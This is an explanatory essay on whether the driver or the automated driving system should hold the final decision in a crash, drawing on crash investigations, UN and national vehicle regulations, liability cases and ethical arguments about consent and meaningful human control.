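# Should the driver or the car make the final decision in a crash, and what do users say they want?

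## The decision in question and who can hold it

Cars with automated driving can steer, accelerate and brake without a person's hands on the controls, but most still carry someone who could take over. When a collision is seconds away, that person and the car may act differently. The final crash decision is the last choice to brake, steer or do nothing that determines whether and how the car crashes. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about who should make it, but the designers of any actual car have to choose a control allocation, the rule for whether the person or the car prevails when both could act. Saying that a car "decides" is shorthand for its software estimating what lies ahead and applying rules that engineers wrote.

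### The last seconds

Suppose a car is driving itself at 100 km/h on a dual carriageway, with a person in the driver's seat. It rounds a bend, and an empty, broken-down van is blocking the lane 85 metres ahead. At that speed the car covers about 28 metres every second, so it would reach the van in about three seconds.

Cameras, radar and laser sensors detect an object. The software classifies it, estimates whether it is moving and compares its likely path with the car's. If the paths cross, the software chooses between braking in lane and swerving into the next one. In this case it brakes, perhaps two and a half seconds before the collision would happen, which is enough time to stop on a dry road. An emergency manoeuvre like this is hard braking or swerving that the car starts by itself to avoid or soften a collision.

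Now the person looks up, sees the van and pulls the wheel towards the next lane. They may have spotted a gap that the software ruled out, or they may have missed a motorcycle coming up from behind. Either way, they are attempting an override, an input that cancels or changes what the car is doing. The car's design determines whether it works. The car can also override the person by cancelling what they are doing.

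Real emergencies are less clear-cut. In March 2018 a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman wheeling a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). Over the next four seconds the software repeatedly changed her label, between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each change erased the record of her earlier movement, so the software kept failing to predict that she was crossing.

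The software did not register an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, and by then avoiding her needed harder braking than Uber allowed it to use. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second pause to prevent violent braking at false alarms. During the pause, the car held back its brakes while the software rechecked the hazard or the operator took over, but nothing warned the operator that the pause had begun. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, an alert sounded and the software started a plan for a gentle slowdown, because Uber had not programmed the car to brake hard merely to soften a crash. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

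Uber's operator formally had the final decision in the crash. Uber relied on her as the main safeguard in an emergency, and she could switch off the automation by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob. But she was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. When considering who should have the final decision, it is therefore also worth asking whether that person will have time to make it.

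### Who is able to act

Much depends on the level of automation. The six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), come from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering standard that carmakers and regulators use as common vocabulary. At Levels 0 and 1 the person does most of the driving. From Level 2 upwards, this is the part that bears on the last seconds:

| Level in use | The person's role | If the person asks for control |
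|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | Driver, who must watch the road throughout | The system lets go at once |
| 3, conditional automation | Standby, who may look away but must take over when asked | The system lets go at once |
| 4, driverless within set conditions | Passenger | The car may delay letting go |
| 5, driverless everywhere | Passenger | The car may delay letting go |

A takeover is when the person starts driving in place of the car, either at the car's request or on their own initiative. Up to Level 3, the person can take over at any moment. From Level 4, the car's designers may make the person wait.

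The automation level describes the feature in use, not the vehicle, so someone can be a passenger on the motorway and the driver again on the exit road. It also describes what the design expects of people, whatever they actually do, so a driver who has stopped watching the road is still the driver. According to TimesLIVE's *Carmakers advance ‘eyes-off’ driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (2026), almost all assisted-driving systems on the market are Level 2, which means the person using them is still the driver.

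Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes the car by itself when it detects an imminent collision. SAE International excludes it from its levels of driving automation because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. It is still relevant here because, for that moment, the car does something the driver did not ask for.

### Five arrangements

The simplest arrangement lets the driver always overrule the car, whether the driver steers into a gap or into a motorcycle. Levels 1 to 3 work roughly this way, but an input the driver means as a correction may cancel everything else the car was doing. In the Tempe car, turning the wheel switched off the whole automated system, including any slowdown it had begun, so a driver who swerved around the van in a car like that would also need to brake.

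Designers can also let the car overrule the driver. AEB is a mild, familiar example. The Volvo that Uber had converted came with a system that warned the driver of a collision ahead and braked if the driver neither braked nor steered away, though Uber had it disabled during automated driving. Such a system mostly acts when the driver has not. *Validation of critical maneuvers based on shared control* (2024) describes a system that opposes the driver more directly. When a driver begins to overtake while the car is holding its lane, the steering motor pushes back harder if the software judges the manoeuvre unsafe. The software considers whether the driver is drifting out of the lane, staying put or returning, and how near the other vehicle is. With the van ahead, the wheel would stiffen against the driver's pull and the car would probably stay in its lane and stop. The car's authority can vary,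 because the software sets a maximum torque for the steering correction, and a determined driver could still overpower it if that maximum were low enough.

In conditional automation, the car asks the driver to take over when it needs to. As Ju and Kim note in *Willingness to take responsibility* (2024), Mercedes-Benz gave drivers ten seconds to respond, in line with United Nations rules. At 100 km/h a car travels almost 280 metres in ten seconds, and the van is 85 metres away. Even if the car sent a request the instant it detected the van, it would reach the van before the ten seconds were up. The car therefore has to respond to the van itself, and its decision stands unless the driver takes the wheel early. Takeover requests suit handovers that the software can predict, such as at the end of the stretch of road where the system works, but they are close to useless for a sudden obstacle.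 A driver who notices the request but doesn't take over is choosing delegation, which means leaving the decision to the car.

Few drivers will face that choice soon. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes BMW and Mercedes-Benz retreating from Level 3. Volkswagen has since introduced it on two models, but according to Carscoops' *Volkswagen's Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See* (2026), Western buyers will not get them.

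A passenger in a driverless taxi may have no driving controls. SAE's public chart of the levels, printed in *Autonomous Vehicle Engineering* (2021), allows for Level 4 taxis without pedals or a steering wheel. A passenger can ask such a car to stop somewhere safe but cannot choose between braking and swerving. In the van example, the car decides because nobody else can act. Driverless taxis are already ordinary on some American streets. Waymo, the largest American operator, had logged more than 270 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026.

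One of those taxis hit a child on 23 January 2026 near a school in Santa Monica, California, after the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The child had minor injuries. The taxi had no safety operator on board, according to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, so no override was available. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that by its own model a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, 2026).

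The remaining arrangement is to make the choice before the trip. A crash setting, also called an "ethics setting", is a rule for whom the car protects when every available action harms someone. The setting has no effect in the van example, because the car can stop. If the car had no room to stop and there were people on both sides, it would follow the setting, which its owner, its manufacturer or a legislature chose long before. Robinson, Smyth and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*, describe this as a shift from a decision that a human makes quickly to one that people design over a longer period.

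A car with a crash setting can still allow an override. Ju and Kim built their survey around a car that approaches a fork at 100 km/h, too fast to stop, with a cliff down one road and a group of pedestrians on the other. The car announces which road it will take, and the driver can still take over and choose the other. Designers who adopt a crash setting therefore also have to decide whether the person inside may cancel it.

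### Two questions that get confused

The van case is an ordinary emergency, in which someone who acts well and soon enough can prevent or reduce the harm, so the question is whether the person or the software does that better. Measurements of reaction time and braking can largely answer it. The cliff case is an unavoidable crash, in which every available action harms someone. The dispute there is over who has the right to choose between a driver and a group of pedestrians, which those measurements cannot settle. Someone could consistently want the car to brake without asking but refuse to let it choose who dies.

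Ordinary emergencies are far more common than choose-the-victim collisions. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) contrasts the roughly 40,200 deaths on American roads in 2016 with the absence of such collisions from the news and court decisions. It calls the circumstances they require "vanishingly unlikely" to coincide. Robinson and colleagues also call these situations rare, but they insist that such crashes can happen and think the problem needs solving before driverless cars spread.

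An unavoidable crash does not always involve a choice of victim. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) describes an automated car boxed in by traffic at a red light while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Even with perfect sensors and instant reactions, the car could not avoid a collision. It could only try to reduce the impact, as it would in an ordinary emergency.

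The choice of victim gets so much attention partly because it resembles the trolley problem, a famous puzzle devised by the philosopher Philippa Foot in 1967. A runaway trolley will kill five workers unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. When a car replaces the trolley, anyone can form an opinion within a minute. The Moral Machine, an online game from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected 39.61 million such decisions from around the world. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) points out that the puzzle has only two options mainly to make discussion easier, and that before a real crash a range of actions is possible and a car's sensors provide probabilities rather than certain outcomes.

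A better reason for the interest is that a car's response has to be chosen deliberately. A human driver in such a crash has only a split second, and few people would call the result a considered judgement. A car needs its instructions beforehand, as *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* stresses, so someone has to work out what it should do, even if such crashes are rare. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, rejects what he calls the "Not Going to Happen Argument" and holds that trolley cases can still inform the ethics of automated driving.

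*Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (Davnall, 2019) presents the sharpest challenge to keeping the questions apart. Davnall argues that, given how tyres behave and how little the car can know about the outcome, braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving. If that is right, the car should brake in a straight line whether it faces the van or the pedestrians, and there is no victim to choose. Robinson and colleagues reply that only braking is itself a policy, and that it needs defending if it means hitting a child in the road when the car could have swerved into a wall. The reply seems fair, because Davnall's argument is about overall risk and leaves open whether the people in the car should bear more of that risk than the people outside it.

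Much of what researchers know about people's wishes comes from imagined unavoidable crashes, but most of the harm that better allocation of control could prevent happens in ordinary emergencies. A person's answer about the cliff is therefore weak evidence of what they would want with the van ahead.

There are three positions on who should make the final decision. One gives it to the driver, another gives it to the car, and the third has people make it before the trip starts. Their defenders disagree about who avoids more harm in the last seconds, who should be blamed afterwards, and what would make people willing to use the car. They also interpret people's wishes differently, partly because a stated preference, what someone says in a survey they want or would do, may not match what that person does at the controls.

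## What cars and vehicle rules allow today

Carmakers and regulators have already had to choose who prevails in the last seconds, and they have chosen differently for different systems. The same pull on the steering wheel can cancel the car's braking, switch off its steering or achieve nothing, depending on which system is active. Details vary between models, but the usual pattern is this:

| System acting | If the person steers | If the person brakes | If the person accelerates |
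|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | A sharp turn usually cancels the braking | Harder braking adds to the car's own | A hard press usually cancels the braking |
| Partial automation | The car stops steering, at least until the person has finished | Speed control switches off | The car speeds up and usually keeps steering |
| Conditional automation | A firm pull takes over the steering, but the car may resist one that would cause a collision | Braking harder than the car takes effect and triggers a takeover request | The car may speed up, and a takeover request follows |
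| Driverless car without controls | Impossible | Impossible, though a passenger can ask for a stop | Impossible |

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that binds most European countries but not the United States, requires every driver to be able to control the vehicle "at all times". That duty is hard to reconcile with cars that brake and steer by themselves, so the treaty's members added a paragraph about such systems, in force since 2016. Under it, a system complies if it either meets the international technical rules for vehicles, which in practice means the UN's vehicle regulations, or "can be overridden or switched off by the driver".

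The technical rules matter more than the treaty, which guarantees the driver the final say only under the second route. Under the first route, drivers have as much authority as the technical rules give them. Since 2022, a further article has let an automated driving system replace the driver altogether, if the country where the car is travelling has rules for such systems and the car meets them.

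### Emergency braking

UN Regulation 152, which governs AEB in cars and vans, requires carmakers to give the driver a way to interrupt the braking. The driver can do so by "any positive action" that shows awareness of the emergency. The regulation's examples are flooring the accelerator and using the indicator. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a consultation draft, reproduces the regulation as an appendix.

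The rules are evidently meant to let drivers who have seen the hazard override the car, and to have the car brake for those who have missed it. But the software can only infer whether a driver has seen the hazard from the movements of the pedals, steering wheel and indicator stalk. Tesla, for example, tells owners that its emergency braking stops if they turn the wheel sharply, accelerate hard, or press and release the brake pedal. A driver in such a car who swerves towards the next lane to avoid the broken-down van therefore also stops the emergency braking. That may be worthwhile if the lane is empty, but if a motorcycle is coming up from behind, the driver causes a collision at speed when the car would probably have stopped in time.

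A driver who stamps on the accelerator instead of the brake by mistake sends the software the same signal as one who is accelerating out of danger. UN Regulation 175, a newer rule, addresses one version of that mistake. If the driver floors the accelerator when the car is standing still with an obstacle about a metre ahead, the system limits the power. Japan plans to require this system in new cars from 2028. The regulation clearly has the car override its driver, but only in a situation where almost nobody could want full acceleration.

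Regulation 152 requires AEB to work between 10 and 60 km/h. Many systems also work at higher speeds, but a car could meet the regulation and still not brake for the van at 100 km/h. The American standard, FMVSS 127, is stricter. NHTSA issued it in 2024 and set a compliance date of September 2029. It requires the car to brake when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent, at any speed from about 10 to 145 km/h. In the tests with a stopped vehicle, the car must avoid contact without the driver braking at up to 80 km/h. At 100 km/h, it has to avoid contact only when the driver brakes too.

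The two standards also differ on whether drivers can switch AEB off beforehand. Regulation 152 lets carmakers fit an off switch if turning AEB off takes at least two deliberate actions and the system comes back on the next time the driver starts the car. NHTSA prohibits controls whose sole purpose is to disable AEB but allows controls that disable it as a side effect, such as a towing mode. It was less concerned with drivers overriding AEB in the moment. In its tests, the driver releases the accelerator once the warning sounds, so a car can pass regardless of how it responds when a driver keeps the pedal down.

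### Partial automation

In partial automation, both the law and the engineering give the driver the final say. UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed under supervision, and its official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, says they "support – but do not replace" the driver. Regulation 79, the older UN rule on steering, requires that the driver can override assisted steering "at any time and by deliberate action". For corrective steering, it also caps the force needed to override the system at 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. Under that cap, a wheel that stiffens against an unsafe overtaking manoeuvre, like the experimental system described earlier, could warn the driver but not overpower them.

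Carmakers differ on what happens after the driver intervenes. In a Tesla, the automated steering switches off when the driver turns the wheel against it. In a General Motors car with Super Cruise, a hands-free motorway system, the driver can steer around something and the system resumes once the car is back in the middle of a lane, which suits small corrections. Tesla's design makes it clearer who is driving, but a driver who only wanted to nudge the car away from a lorry then has to do all the steering.

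Pressing the accelerator usually overrides the car's chosen speed but leaves the automated steering on. In a Tesla, the cruise control will not brake while the driver's foot is on the pedal, and the car displays a message to that effect. Because the wheel still moves by itself, the driver may think the car is still driving and not realize that the cruise control will no longer slow for an obstacle. That misunderstanding contributed to a death in Florida that led to the most important American verdict on shared control so far.

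Recent amendments to the UN rules let drivers take their hands off the wheel in some assisted driving systems. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, objects to this in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, arguing that people pay less attention as a system gets more capable, yet the driver "remains 100% legally responsible" for what the car does. The objection is strong in an emergency, because a driver who needs a second to find the wheel may not be able to override the car in time.

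### Conditional automation

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, the function behind the Level 3 cars that Mercedes-Benz and BMW sold in Europe. It applies only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. Once active, the system drives "instead of the driver", in the words of a summary on the legal database Lexploria, and must manage every situation, including its own failures. A later amendment raised the speed limit from 60 km/h to 130 km/h.

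The regulation's emergency provisions cover the van example. The car has about 70 metres left when it starts to brake, so it must slow at roughly 5.5 metres per second squared to stop in time. Under the regulation, any braking demand above 5 metres per second squared is an emergency manoeuvre, which the car must carry out without waiting for the driver.

A driver who pulls the wheel ordinarily takes over the steering once the pull passes a threshold of force and duration, which varies with how attentive the driver appears to be. The driver's braking also takes effect if it is harder than the car's. Pressing either pedal firmly enough triggers a takeover request, so that an accidental press does not leave the car with no one steering.

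There are two exceptions for emergencies. If the software detects that the driver's steering, braking or accelerating is creating an imminent risk of collision, the effect of that input "may be reduced or suppressed by the system". During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may also delay switching itself off until the risk of collision has passed.

If the lane beside the van is empty, the driver's pull on the wheel should work. If the sensors have detected a motorcycle in that lane, the car may hold its course and keep braking. Who decides therefore depends on the software's estimate of what the driver is about to hit. This helps a driver who has missed a real motorcycle, but it thwarts one who correctly sees that the "motorcycle" is a shadow. The regulation uses "may" rather than "shall", so carmakers can include the exception or leave it out, and two approved cars could respond differently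 to the same pull.

The car must give the driver at least ten seconds to take over before it starts its fallback, a gradual stop called a minimum risk manoeuvre, unless something in the car has failed severely. The fallback normally slows the car at no more than 4 metres per second squared. From 100 km/h, stopping at that rate takes about seven seconds and 96 metres, which is more than the distance to the van. The fallback protects a driver who has fallen asleep as the motorway ends.

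The most carefully written rules on whether the driver or the car prevails in an emergency are for Level 3 systems, which hardly any cars on sale in the West have. Mercedes-Benz and BMW have both retreated from Level 3. Mercedes-Benz had offered Drive Pilot on the S-Class and EQS at up to 95 km/h in Germany, and BMW had offered a system on the 7 Series at up to 60 km/h. Chinese regulators issued their first Level 3 permits in December 2025, to one model from Changan and one from Arcfox, for use by approved operators on designated roads.

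### Cars without a wheel

Private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025 to 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Most are ordinary cars with extra sensors, and they still have a steering wheel and pedals. Since September 2025, Amazon-owned Zoox has carried passengers in Las Vegas in a purpose-built pod with facing seats and no driving controls. When NHTSA proposed in 2026 to adapt one of its safety standards to vehicles without driving controls, it noted that consumers could not buy one at the time.

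Cars without a steering wheel can still get help from people. When Waymo's software requests help, remote staff can tell it whether a lane is closed, for example, but they do not steer. German law requires every Level 4 car to have a "technical supervisor", a person outside the car who can approve a manoeuvre or switch the system off, after which the car brings itself to a safe stop. Neither kind of help would arrive in time for the van, because someone watching a screen would have only three seconds to notice the alert, understand the scene and respond. The software therefore makes the final decision in a crash.

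### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems. The rules consist of two legal instruments that share a technical core and cover Level 3 automation and above. UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement, under which countries recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to put the regulation into national law.

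Unlike the older regulations, the new rules contain few numbers. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a briefing by lawyers at Covington, explains that a manufacturer must show in a documented "safety case" that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The car's driving must not cause a collision. If a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity", according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which quotes the January draft. This duty requires engineers to reduce harm but does not specify whose harm to reduce first.

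The new rules allow more limits on the driver's ability to override the car than Regulation 157 does. Inside Global Tech lists disabling the manual controls while the system is driving among the draft's safeguards against foreseeable misuse. Regulation 157 treats suppressing the driver's input as an exception for imminent danger, but under the draft a manufacturer could present locked controls as a normal safety feature. The point was still unsettled in June 2025, when China submitted a proposal to amend the draft's provision on "suppression of controls", listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025).

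The answer also depends on whether the car needs a person ready to take over. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide by a vehicle-security company, distinguishes features that rely on a "fallback user" from features that do not. If there is a fallback user, the system must check that this person is ready before transferring control. If the person does not respond, the car brings itself to a safe state. In effect, this delays deactivation until someone fit to drive has taken over. That makes sense for a planned handover. In an emergency, the car may not hand control to a person who has just woken up, which is probably what the drafters intended.

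For cars without controls, the more important change was to existing regulations. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the forum amended about 90 of them at the same session so that they can apply to vehicles without traditional driver controls. Older rules on braking and steering were written for a driver using hands and feet. One set of amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, relaxes the manual-control requirements in the braking regulations for two new classes of automated vehicle, so designers no longer have to fit a pedal just to comply. It also sets baseline requirements for manual and remote control of these vehicles' steering.

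None of this was binding by early December 2026. Under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), members of the 1958 agreement have six months from 30 July 2026 to object to Regulation 185. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the members object. It therefore cannot take effect in roughly a month, as WAM expected. Blocking it would take objections from 13 of the 62 members, which looks unlikely because more than half of the members took part in the June vote and all of those backed the text.

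The UN rules don't by themselves change anything in the United States. Sidley's lawyers think the country "almost certainly will not" copy the UN text into its own regulations, though they expect it to influence what American regulators regard as good evidence of safety. The text may also change soon. In November 2026, seven members, including China, the European Union and the United States, jointly asked for authority to prepare amendments to both instruments, according to Newly Possible's *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

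### Who is liable around a takeover

Technical rules determine whether an override works, and liability law determines who is responsible for the result. Countries differ in how they assign responsibility for the same few seconds of driving. Criminal guilt and the duty to compensate victims also follow separate rules.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility between the person in the car and the company behind its driving system. It creates the role of "user-in-charge", someone who is in a position to drive while an approved system does the driving. Before a takeover request, the user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives, even if it speeds or causes a crash. They remain responsible for other things, such as being fit to drive and having insurance. The company answers to the regulator for how the system drives.

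The immunity continues for a set period after a takeover request, which the Act calls a "transition demand". Once that period ends, the person is legally responsible as a driver, whether or not they have touched the wheel. If they take control earlier, the immunity ends at that moment, so someone who grabs the wheel to avoid the van and hits the motorcycle counts as the driver in that crash. A court could take the emergency into account in judging how well they drove, but they would have kept the immunity if they had sat still and let the car brake.

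The British system is simpler for victims. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays for a crash that the car causes while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The immunity is not yet of practical use because ministers still have to settle much of the scheme. In July, Gardner (2026) noted in *UN automated driving regulation* that the Act needs secondary legislation on approval, authorisation and operator licensing.

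Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, a person who activates a Level 3 system and uses it to control the car is still the driver, even though they are not steering. They may turn their attention away from the road but must remain alert enough to respond. When the car signals them to take over, they must do so "without undue delay". The same duty applies without a signal if obvious circumstances should have made them realize that the system could no longer handle the conditions. A driver who ignores a signal and keeps reading is at fault, but one who takes over promptly and still crashes may not be.

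In Germany, the car's registered keeper is liable to victims regardless of fault, up to a cap that is twice as high when an automated system causes the crash. The driver is liable too, unless they can show that they were not to blame. To make this proof possible, the law requires the car to record when control changed hands and when the system requested a takeover. That record would be important evidence in a dispute over an override. The law also requires that the driver can override or deactivate the system "at any time", which is hard to reconcile with the exception in Regulation 157 for inputs that would cause a collision. If a car resisted the driver's input and hit something, a court would have to decide which of them had been in control. For Level 4 cars, a separate provision restricts how they may treat people in an unavoidable crash.

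American states write their own rules, and Florida's are among the clearest. Florida's traffic code treats an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator while it is engaged, whether or not anyone is in the car. If a car that still relies on a human operator detects a failure, it must alert that person and be able to stop if they cannot take over. The system therefore remains the operator until the person takes control. This rule concerns traffic law and does not determine how a jury divides damages. It also does not cover partial automation, which is what nearly everyone drives.

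In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami had to deal with that gap when it decided who was responsible for a Tesla crash. In April 2019 George McGee was driving near Key Largo with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. His foot was on the accelerator. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, because pressing the accelerator had overridden the automation. The jury assigned McGee two-thirds of the responsibility and Tesla one-third, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it punitive damages.

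Under the car's design, McGee made the final crash decision, because his foot cancelled the braking that might have saved Benavides Leon. The jury evidently did not think that an override a driver makes without realising it should settle who is responsible. Carmakers that give drivers the final decision therefore cannot count on drivers bearing all the liability.

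## The case for giving the driver the last word

In the Florida crash, George McGee was able to override the car, and he did so by accident. People who want drivers to have the final decision argue mainly about who is entitled to make a decision that may kill, and whom others can fairly blame for it. Most don't claim that drivers react faster than software, and only one of their four main arguments depends on drivers noticing something the car has missed.

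### Consent to the risk

Jason Millar, who writes on the ethics of engineering, made the argument from consent on Robohub, a robotics website, using what he calls the tunnel problem. A driverless car is about to enter a narrow mountain tunnel when a child trips and falls in its path. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill its passenger.

The passenger may die because of the decision made in a crash. Nobody should make such a decision for a competent adult without consent, which is why doctors may not operate on patients who refuse. A carmaker that programs the decision makes it without asking the passenger. Millar concludes that the decision should belong to the person in the car, and he calls the alternative paternalism by design. Engineering ethics has a similar principle. *When Safer Than Average Human Drivers* lists informed consent and voluntary acceptance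 among five factors that determine whether a risk is morally acceptable.

The obvious objection is that the child bears the risk too but has no say. A patient who refuses surgery usually endangers only themselves, whereas a passenger who refuses to hit the wall kills the child. Millar could correctly reply that the carmaker doesn't have the child's consent either, but that gives the passenger no better claim to decide than a legislature, which at least has to consider both the passenger and the child. The argument works best when only the people in the car are at risk, for example when the car will certainly leave the road and could hit either a wall or a ditch.

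Drivers can also give consent before a crash begins. In IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015), Millar argues for giving users more direct control over a device's settings, partly because it makes their consent better informed. Someone who unknowingly relies on a default setting that nobody explained may not have given informed consent. This argument supports letting drivers choose a well-explained crash setting in advance at least as much as it supports letting them override the car during a crash.

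Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, apply a similar argument to ordinary driving. They warn that when technology bypasses people's own decisions, designers and manufacturers may make personal choices that they have no right or particular competence to make. Respect for a person's own driving decisions, such as when to overtake, therefore favours conditional automation over driverless cars. But autonomy also includes the freedom to travel and live as one wants, and they think only full automation can deliver some of those benefits. A blind person, for example, would not benefit from the right to take over the driving.

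### What the software misses

Software sometimes misreads a scene that the driver reads correctly. The driver can prevent a crash in those cases only by overruling the software, so the car should allow it. In 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot failed to detect a lorry crossing the road and drove into it, killing the driver. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) note in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* that the car would have stopped if the driver had braked in time.

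However, a driver with the last word can overrule a car that was about to do the right thing. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that as the software improves, such interventions may cause more accidents than they prevent. They also doubt that anyone can stay alert for such a rare event. Cars in Germany had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. If an automated car had one every two million kilometres, a driver who travels 15,000 kilometres a year would be needed less than once every 130 years.

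*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes the systems that steer aircraft away from each other. In a split-second emergency, pilots defer to the system by default, but they can override it, and policies set out when they should, such as when the other aircraft's pilot is obviously overriding that aircraft's system. Drivers could likewise have the last word but rarely use it. But pilots train for these situations, and a driver who has three seconds before hitting a van can't work through a policy.

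Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would keep the driver's role as long as it demonstrably reduces accidents. That seems the right test, but it means the software's fallibility is a reason to allow overrides only until measurements of drivers' performance show that overrides do more harm than good.

### Someone to answer for a death

The argument from answerability comes largely from the debate about autonomous weapons. Whoever makes a decision that may kill should be able to give reasons for it and take the blame if the reasons are bad. Software can do neither, so a person should make the decision, and in a car that person is the driver.

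*Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report by Germany's Ethics Commission for the transport minister, supports part of this case. It says a choice between one life and another depends too much on the actual situation for anyone to program it in an ethically unquestionable way. It also says no system can be standardised to "replace or anticipate the decision of a responsible driver". Its reasoning is partly legal. In Germany, a driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully but not necessarily culpably. A court judges culpability afterwards, from the circumstances, and an engineer can't turn that judgement into a general rule for future crashes.

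But engineers and executives can answer for a death too. The same Ethics Commission says that accountability shifts with automated driving from the motorist to manufacturers, operators and policymaking bodies. Defenders of the driver can reply that responsibility gets lost in a large organisation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this could happen with weapons. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the machine can do.

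The danger is real, and it is a reason to make a particular person accountable, but that person need not be the driver. A driver who swerves on reflex hasn't weighed any reasons either, even if they can give some in court.

### What counts as control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory of "meaningful human control" sets two conditions that are more demanding than having a person present. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or facts were different, the system's behaviour would change to match.

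A system needs to get the right result for the right reason. One image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow in the background. A car that brakes for a broken-down van only because its hazard lights are flashing has the same fault, since it would hit a van whose lights were off because of a flat battery.

The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. That person need not be in control at the moment of the crash. A drunk driver, for example, may be incapable of driving safely, but responsibility for the crash traces back to the decision to drink.

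Holding a steering wheel doesn't by itself meet either condition, as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio show with the 2016 Tesla crash. The car responded to the driver's immediate intentions, since it would have slowed if he had braked, but not to his intention to arrive safely. It did not detect the lorry, and it did not slow down and stop at the roadside when he ignored repeated warnings. Tracing may also have failed if the driver overestimated both the car and his own ability to step in, perhaps encouraged by the name "Autopilot". A manufacturer that knows such limits but leaves the driver responsible puts the responsibility on someone who may not understand them.

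Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, studied tracking in interviews with 99 users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, a Level 2 system. They searched for remarks that connected the car's driving with safety or trust, then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted. They counted 61 of 125 instances in which it had not. This shows that a car can fail to track a driver's reasons even when the driver can take over at any time. It doesn't measure how often the car gets things wrong, because the search terms selected the remarks.

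Some drivers also felt safe when the car was not doing what they wanted, because they could take over. One said they felt very safe because they kept a foot on the accelerator almost all the time, ready to override sudden braking. The study did not test tracing, but some answers suggest how it could fail. One driver was happy to leave lane changes to the car because "I know the car is safe". That driver is still responsible for every lane change, but if their confidence is misplaced, they don't understand the system.

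Drivers can misjudge their control in a simulator too. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, had 24 drivers overtake traffic in a simulated car that sometimes steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. Drivers said they felt in control when they could easily override the car, and lost that feeling when the wheel pushed against them. Yet slower reactions to the failure were associated with higher ratings of control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The sample was small and young, and the researchers treat their results as preliminary.

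Meaningful human control can even require the car to overrule the driver. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that more automation sometimes means more human control, if it makes the car better at serving people's reasons. They sketch a rule under which the car follows an immediate command unless it conflicts with a broader aim of the driver or society. In one of their stories, a tired man tries to drive past a crash, and his car disables the pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help. Their theory allows such a car, though they don't advocate it.

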